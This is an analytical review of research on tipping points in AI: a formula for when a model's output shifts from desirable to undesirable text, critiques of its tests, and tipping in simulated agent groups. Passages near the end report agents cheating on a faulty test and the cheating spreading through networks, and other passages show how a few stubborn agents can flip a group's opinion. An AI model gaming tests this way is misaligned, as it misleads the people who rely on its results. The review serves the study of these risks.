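Let A be the vector of the prompt, B that of the desirable output and D that of the undesirable output. Each can stand for a single token or for a group of sentences with similar meanings. After n desirable outputs, the last token is B. The prompt then has a weight proportional to exp(A·B), and each B has one proportional to exp(B·B). The gap between the two scores, c·D − c·B, is therefore proportional to

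exp(A·B)·[A·(D − B)] + n·exp(B·B)·[B·(D − B)]

The first term is the influence of the prompt, and the second is that of the model's own output. The switch comes when the sum reaches zero, which happens at

n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] · exp(A·B − B·B)

rounded up to a whole number. There are three cases:

- If A·D is larger than A·B, the prompt already favors D, and the shift is immediate.
- If A·B is larger than A·D, but B·D is larger than B·B, the model starts with B. Each B then adds more to the score of D than to its own, so the shift comes after n* outputs.
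- If A·B is larger than A·D and B·B is larger than B·D, the model starts with B and never switches.

B's dot product with D can be larger than its dot product with itself if D is longer than B, because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. If all vectors had the same length, a delayed shift would be impossible.

### A worked example

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) uses the vectors A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), apart from a third entry that is zero in all of them. The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710, so this is the delayed case. The formula gives

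n* = (0.143/0.0377)·exp(−0.358) = 2.65

which rounds up to 3. Going through the steps one at a time gives the same answer:

| Desirable outputs so far | Weight on the prompt | Score of B | Score of D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| 1 | 41% | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| 2 | 26% | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| 3 | 19% | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

The prompt keeps the model producing B, but the prompt's weight shrinks as the answer gets longer. Once that weight falls below 20.9%, the model switches to D and keeps producing it.

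A prompt that contains A twice doubles n* to 5.3, so the switch comes after six outputs. Adding a token whose vector is at right angles to those of both B and D does not change n*. Johnson and Huo therefore argue that saying "please" to a chatbot has a negligible effect on when it tips, but they assume that polite words have such vectors and did not measure this.

Small changes in the vectors can delay the switch or prevent it. If the first entry of D falls from 0.866 to 0.83, the switch comes after 14 outputs instead of 3, and at 0.82 or below it never comes. In the terms used for the other cases, this entry is a control parameter with a threshold at 0.82, while the number of outputs only measures time.

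### Adding more layers

A real model has many layers, each of which adds its result to the vectors it receives. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the derivation to any number of attention layers, again without learned matrices. The vector that determines the next output is still a mixture of A and B, and the switch comes when the share of A falls to

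[B·(D − B)] / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

In the example this is again 20.9%. Additional layers retain more of the prompt, which delays the switch. The extended formula does not give the step directly, because it is still necessary to calculate how the share of A falls as the answer grows.

It also leaves out normalization, which rescales the vectors, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, still tipped into repeating itself when Huo and Johnson removed both. Attention alone can therefore produce such a shift, although the other parts change which words the model produces and can change when the shift happens.

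### Tests on trained models

Applying the formula to a trained model requires measuring the three vectors. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) wrote six desirable phrases for each topic, such as "The Earth is round", and six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". They averaged the vectors of each set in the model's second-to-last layer to get B and D. For A, they used the conversation so far, averaged in the same way.

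The test used seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion weights. The questions were "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed. No part of the formula was fitted to the models.

Some of this agreement is built into the test. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), which presents an earlier version of the test, defines an observed shift as the first step where the text's vector has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The forecast of an immediate shift applies the same comparison after the first generated token. The forecast and the observation could therefore agree even if the meaning of the text had not changed.

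A second check avoids this problem by having another language model, Claude, judge each generated sentence as desirable or undesirable. Human judgments matched Claude's labels. For the six smaller models, the formula's classification agreed with these labels in 16 of 18 cases. Both errors involved negation, where sentences with opposite meanings share most of their words, as in "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat".

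But most of the shifts were immediate, and someone who always predicted an immediate shift would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. Johnson and Huo compare their 19 correct predictions out of 21 with coin tossing, which would get at least 19 right about once in 9,000 attempts. A forecaster with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each prediction would do as well about once in 23 attempts. Even this second comparison overstates the evidence, because the seven models answered the same three questions and the researchers used the same phrases for all of them.

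The choice of phrases adds uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each set, the results for most combinations of model and question ranged from a lean toward B to a lean toward D. They rely instead on the agreement between models, which all leaned toward D on the Earth and vaccine questions, and on a second set of phrases that gave the same directions. On the question about hurting people, three of the six models were too close to the boundary to classify. They list the class imbalance, the sensitivity to phrases and the dependence between cases as caveats.

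### The exact step

Predicting the right class is much easier than predicting the right step. In the earlier version, Johnson and Huo scaled all vectors to the same length before calculating the step. Under their own derivation, this scaling rules out a delayed shift, but the formula gave a delay of four for GPT-2 and the vaccine question. The prompt already leaned toward D, so the numerator and denominator were both negative and the result was positive. GPT-2 did write safe text first, but the derivation implies an immediate shift here, so the match does not support the derivation. The later version keeps the vectors' original lengths and reports zero whenever the text leans toward D.

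The most precise result on timing comes from a simulation in *Fusion-fission forecasts*. The simple attention head switched at step 4. In 50 runs of a more complete model, 40 switched at step 5, and the average switching step was 5.1. The more complete model was a single transformer block with ten attention heads, normalization and a feed-forward layer, not a trained language model, and it worked on artificial vectors with 30 entries. Its attention weights were a fixed pattern plus a little random noise, so the 50 runs were similar from the start.

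Adding the layer's input to its output moved the switch forward to step 2, and normalization largely undid this. In the simulation, a complete block kept roughly the same timing as a simple head, but training could change the weights far more than the noise did.

### Longer conversations

Johnson and Huo also extended the formula to conversations with several turns and tested its implications on 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection of chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm. An undesirable reply was more likely if more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's latest message had been undesirable (2.7). The length of the conversation made no clear difference (1.04). They count this as a confirmed prediction because they had published the formula eleven months before the collection appeared.

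A simple competing account also predicts this order of effects, although the paper argues that none does. Conversations may differ in how prone they are to undesirable content, because of their topic or the user. If so, the whole history gives a better estimate of this tendency than one message does, so it predicts the next reply better. The analysis also used labels attached to the messages and calculated no dot products.

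The vectors for commercial chatbots are not public. Johnson and Huo match features of the formula to general patterns in reports of harmful answers, such as the rate of harm varying by topic, but many other explanations would fit those patterns.

Agents that use tools differ even more from the tested cases. Search results and error messages enter the text during the conversation and change its vector, so a forecast made at the start goes out of date. Recalculating it at every turn takes only a few dot products, but the new forecast still can't account for tool outputs that haven't arrived. The tests on the seven models covered at most 300 generated tokens. In a much longer context, averaging all the tokens into one vector could hide a short but dangerous instruction. Someone also has to describe the undesirable behavior in advance, which is difficult if an agent might fail in an unfamiliar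 way.

### An outside test and the physicists' response

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested the underlying picture of attention, in which tokens interact in pairs like small magnets. For each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, they calculated how strongly the head should favor a correct answer over a wrong one on 20 factual prompts, then compared the results with the whole model's preferences. The strongest correlation was about −0.70, meaning that the head tended to push against the answer the model preferred.

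Bhattacharjee and Lee regard this as strong evidence for the picture. But they chose the head from 144, and if the heads were independent, at least one would show a correlation this strong by chance about 10% of the time. Switching the head off on one prompt hardly changed the model's preference, while switching off a head with a low correlation changed it considerably. They did not test when an output shifts, so their results neither confirm nor refute the timing formula.

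In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (2026), Johnson and Huo accept that the theory is highly simplified, comparing it to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation. They add that later layers amplify the competition between B and D. In the largest Pythia model, the text's lean toward D grew about 400-fold between the early and late layers on the question about the Earth, compared with 25-fold on a question about the capital of France. This supports measuring the vectors in a late layer, but it does not test the predicted step.

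### Forecasts with and without a mechanism

Variance and autocorrelation can be used without a theory of how a model works, but they need a long enough record of fluctuations around a stable state. The worked example has no such record, because greedy decoding produces no random fluctuations and only three outputs come before the switch. The desirable behavior was also a transient rather than a stable state, because a context made up entirely of B already favors D. The formula can still forecast the switch from the prompt alone if the mechanism and the vectors are right.

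A simpler method is to track the gap between the scores of D and B, but this can raise false alarms. In the example, the gap approaches zero and then crosses it, going from −0.143 to −0.037, −0.009 and finally 0.004. If the first entry of D is 0.81 instead, the gap also shrinks, from −0.164 to −0.038 after three outputs and −0.018 after ten, but then levels off at −0.008. Extrapolating the early trend would wrongly predict a switch, whereas the formula correctly predicts none, because B·B is larger than B·D.

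To find out whether this advantage holds for trained models, researchers would have to forecast the exact step of the shift for many new prompts, including ones that lead to no shift. The test on the 21 cases only distinguished immediate shifts from delayed ones, so it does not give a false-alarm rate for conversations that stay desirable.

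## Tipping points in groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's messages. A group can tip even though no agent's weights change, because each agent responds to what the others do. The theory of tipping points also fits a group better than it fits a single answer from a model. In a group, it is fairly clear which quantities could settle back after a disturbance, such as the number of agents still alive or the share that holds an opinion, and the group can run long enough to fluctuate around a stable state.

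### A town that can die out

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in a simulated town called CIVA. Their main experiments start with 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day the agents exchange messages, and each agent chooses one of three factories to work in. The workers at a factory share its output equally. An agent needs about one unit of resources a day and dies if it runs out. It can also give resources away, spend them to create a new agent, or attack another agent. A successful attack kills the victim and gives the victim's resources to the attacker.

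A passage in each agent's prompt strengthens or removes one of ten basic human values. To remove benevolence, for example, the prompt tells the agent to disregard others' needs and focus on its own advantage. When every agent had this prompt, the population soon collapsed. When the prompts removed tradition instead, the population boomed briefly.

To look for tipping points, Zhang and colleagues estimated the average daily change in population at each population size. The population is at equilibrium where the average change is zero. The equilibrium is stable if smaller communities tend to grow and larger ones to shrink, and unstable if they do the opposite. For example, if communities of 5 lose 0.2 agents a day on average, communities of 15 gain 0.2 and communities of 30 lose 0.2, then the unstable size is between 5 and 15 and the stable one is between 15 and 30. As in the yeast experiment,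 the two sizes would meet at a saddle-node bifurcation, so the distance between them indicates how close the community is to that point.

The runs for this analysis started with 3 to 33 agents, and each agent had a 50% chance of receiving the prompt that removes the value. The last column of the table gives the recovery time, 1/r, that the autocorrelation would imply if the standard formula held.

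| Value removed | Distance between stable and unstable size | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

As the theory predicts, communities with a shorter distance have a higher autocorrelation. The sizes of the changes fit the theory less well. In the simplest saddle-node equation, the distance between the two states and the recovery rate both equal 2√m, so they change in proportion. In CIVA, removing tradition increases the distance by only 13%, but the implied recovery rate nearly triples.

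It is also unclear why the town should have an unstable size. A factory with n workers produces a share 1/(1 + exp(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity. Output per worker falls with every worker who joins, from 18% of capacity with one worker to 8% with six and 6% with fifteen. Small communities therefore have more to share per worker, and if they tend to die out, the cause must be something else, such as attacks or too few new agents.

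### Does the autocorrelation measure recovery?

The difference between 0.985 and 0.993 is probably smaller than the sampling error. Single runs in CIVA lasted at most 50 or 100 days. By the standard-error formula used for field data, an autocorrelation near 0.985 estimated from 100 days has an error of about 0.017, twice the difference.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the error by pooling pairs of successive days from many runs. They drew 5,320 pairs per condition in ten rounds of resampling. The difference of 0.008 would be almost three standard errors if all these pairs were independent, but resampling the same runs adds no information. If each round drew 532 pairs, the standard error based on one round would be about 0.009, larger than the difference.

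A more basic problem is that the implied recovery times, such as 142 days, are too long to observe in runs of 50 or 100 days, so something else probably makes successive days alike. One possible cause is a trend. A population that grows by exactly one agent a day has a lag-1 correlation of 1, although nothing has disturbed it and nothing is recovering. Another is a difference in average population between runs. If half the runs fluctuate around 15 agents and half around 25, measuring every deviation from the common mean of 20 gives a correlation of about 0.96, even if each fluctuation is only one agent in size and vanishes by the next day. Zhang and colleagues measured deviations from a mean, but they do not report removing trends or using a separate mean for each run.

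The results at longer intervals also suggest that the simple formula does not apply. Without tradition, the autocorrelation turned negative after 8 to 10 days. A system with a single recovery rate and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.958 would still have an autocorrelation of about 0.7 after 8 days.

The analysis also includes only communities that survived, so it leaves out the ones that tipped. It compares separate communities under different prompts, just as the yeast experiment compared separate cultures at fixed dilution factors. It therefore doesn't show how long before collapse a warning would appear in a single community.

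CIVA would allow a better test, because experimenters can use the share of agents with a given prompt as a control parameter. Zhang and colleagues tried shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, with three runs at each. They report abrupt changes, but place the change for missing benevolence near 25% in one passage and near 50% in another. An experimenter could instead raise the share slowly within a running community, remove a few agents at each step, and measure how long the population takes to return to its earlier size.

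### Following the majority

A simpler experiment has a calculable threshold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents' opinions and states which of the two it supports. The agents have no memory, so the current list of opinions is the group's entire state.

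Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. It is 1 if everyone supports A and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

P(A) = ½·(1 + tanh[b(m + h)])

where b measures how strongly the agents follow the majority and h is their own bias toward A. With b = 2 and h = 0, an agent that sees 60% support for A (m = 0.2) chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. The group settles where

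m = tanh[b(m + h)]

Physicists use this equation to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others. In that setting, h stands for an outside magnetic field.

If b is below 1, the group has one stable state. If b is above 1 and the bias is weak, it has two, one for each opinion, with an unstable state between them. A group can then stay with an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. For b = 2, the equation has the same form as the equation for the single neuron with two stable states, with 2h as the constant input. The state opposed to the bias therefore disappears when the bias exceeds 0.27.

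### How many stubborn agents it takes

Suppose now that a group supports A and that someone adds agents who always support B. Let z be the number of these stubborn agents for each regular one. The regular agents respond to the average opinion M of the whole group,

M = (m − z)/(1 + z)

and settle where m = tanh[b(M + h)]. Their support for A stops being a stable state when a small change in m changes the right-hand side by the same amount, which happens where

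b(1 − m²) = 1 + z

For b = 2 and h = 0, the solution is m ≈ 0.637 and z ≈ 0.189. So about 19 stubborn agents for every 100 regular ones, or 16% of the whole group, are enough to tip the regular agents. With 50 regular agents, it takes 10 stubborn ones.

The recovery rate is 1 − b(1 − m²)/(1 + z) per round, where each regular agent takes one turn per round on average. The table shows how the rate changes in a group with 50 regular agents.

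| Stubborn agents | Regular agents that support A | Recovery rate per round | Autocorrelation from round to round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 87% | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Critical slowing down should therefore precede this tipping point, while support for A still looks solid. But the warning comes late, and may be too late in a small group. With nine stubborn agents, chance makes m fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and the unstable state is only 0.22 away, so the group will probably tip before anyone adds the tenth. De Marzo and colleagues measured where groups tip but not how fast they recover, so the predicted slowing remains untested.

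Removing the stubborn agents does not return the group to A, because the state in which everyone supports B is also stable without them. In this example, switching the group back would take another ten stubborn agents, this time favoring A.

### How well the calculation fits real agents

De Marzo and colleagues estimated b and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs lay in the region with two stable states, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary of this region, they chose 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model disfavors. Groups inside the calculated region mostly kept that opinion, while those outside it moved to the one the model favors.

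They also added stubborn agents and later removed them. 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 agents running Gemma to the opinion that people should be classified by biological sex rather than gender self-identification, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

In a further test, they changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The groups jumped at different points in the two directions, and on average these points were close to the calculated ones. Some of the gap between the two jump points may come from the speed of the sweep. The group had 50 update steps to adjust after each change. If one step means one agent's turn, each agent answered only about once, which is too few near a tipping point, where recovery is slow. The groups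 that kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents left are better evidence for two stable states, because the stubborn agents were no longer influencing them.

This approach is useful because one can calculate the threshold before any group exists. Since b and h describe how a single agent responds to a list, one can measure them by showing an agent made-up lists. The method works only if those lists resemble what the agents will see later. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some pairs of opinions across the boundary. The agents in these experiments also gave no reasons for their opinions and had nothing to gain or lose.

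### Who the challengers are and where they sit

The threshold also depends on which alternative the committed agents promote. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, studied groups in which random pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same word, using their memory of recent attempts. The researchers calculated how many committed agents it would take to replace a word the group had already agreed on. For one pair of words and a DeepSeek model, 3% of the group was enough to switch the rest from one word to the other, but the reverse switch took more than 63%.

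A group that resists one challenger may therefore give way to another. Moving the group to a third word first can reduce the total number of committed agents needed, although fewer than 10% of the routes with one such detour did so. These differences limit what an early-warning indicator can show, because the recovery rate of an undisturbed group is a single number and the group's threshold varies by challenger.

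In the experiments described so far, every agent could meet every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using response probabilities measured from four language models. On a network where a few agents have very many connections, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. The match with the 16% calculated above is a coincidence. A threshold measured in a fully mixed group can therefore greatly overestimate the share of committed agents needed to tip a group connected by a network.

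In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) calculate when a few well-informed people could pull a society out of false beliefs that chatbots reinforce. They have checked the result only against simulations of their own equations, not with real agents.

### Contagion without a critical number

A behavior can also spread through a group without needing a minimum number of agents to start it. Whether it needs a minimum depends on how an agent's response grows with the number of others it sees adopting the behavior.

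Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that an agent's response to its peers can produce a threshold. They told an agent running a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers already accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. As that number increased, the agent's probability of accepting the claim followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. For a plausible claim, the probability passed one half at 3 accepting peers if the peers were experts and at 9.4 if they were unreliable.

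The researchers then connected 30 such agents in networks, and the results had several features of a true tipping point. Near the threshold, identical runs ended with either most agents convinced or few. Once the whole group believed the claim, it kept believing it after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had started the spread. The claim also reached more agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbors are often neighbors of each other, than in random ones (67% compared with 43%). Clustering helps when agents need several examples, because the same few believers can reach an agent together.

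Vaid's agents responded differently to accepted cheats. As with gpt-4.1, the first example had most of the effect on gpt-5.6-terra. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 17% to 58%, and three raised it to 68%. If each cheat had the same independent chance of leading an agent to cheat, three would have raised it to 89%. The response curve therefore flattens from the start instead of forming an S, and a single cheater may be enough to start the spread.

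Vaid also built networks of 256 agents running gpt-5.6-luna, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent saw its six neighbors' previous code, but not whether that code had been accepted or rejected. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached somewhat more agents in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), although the experiment had little power to detect this difference. The temperature claims showed the opposite pattern.

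Some of this cheating arose without contagion. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors. Most of the early cheaters must therefore have started without a cheat to copy. They may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

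Steady growth from 11% to 30% can also occur without a threshold. The simple equation used earlier for the spread of an exploit produces such growth from any starting share above zero.

Such contagion can still have a threshold in how easily the behavior spreads, as epidemics do. An outbreak dies out if each cheater leads, on average, fewer than one other agent to cheat, and it can grow if that average is above one. As the average approaches one from below, outbreaks take longer to fade, so critical slowing down could give a warning. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to unsafe behavior in general. It cautions that one has to estimate the average for each deployment, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

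Vaid's experiments suggest two ways to vary this number. One is to have honest agents post warnings about the faulty test, which held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. The other is to change the problem. On a second problem, also with a planted cheater, none of the other agents cheated in 3,055 submissions. The two problems may lie on opposite sides of an epidemic threshold, or the second cheat may simply have been harder to copy. Finding out would require testing many problems or strengths of warning between these extremes, with enough networks at each to measure how often an outbreak dies out and how long that takes.
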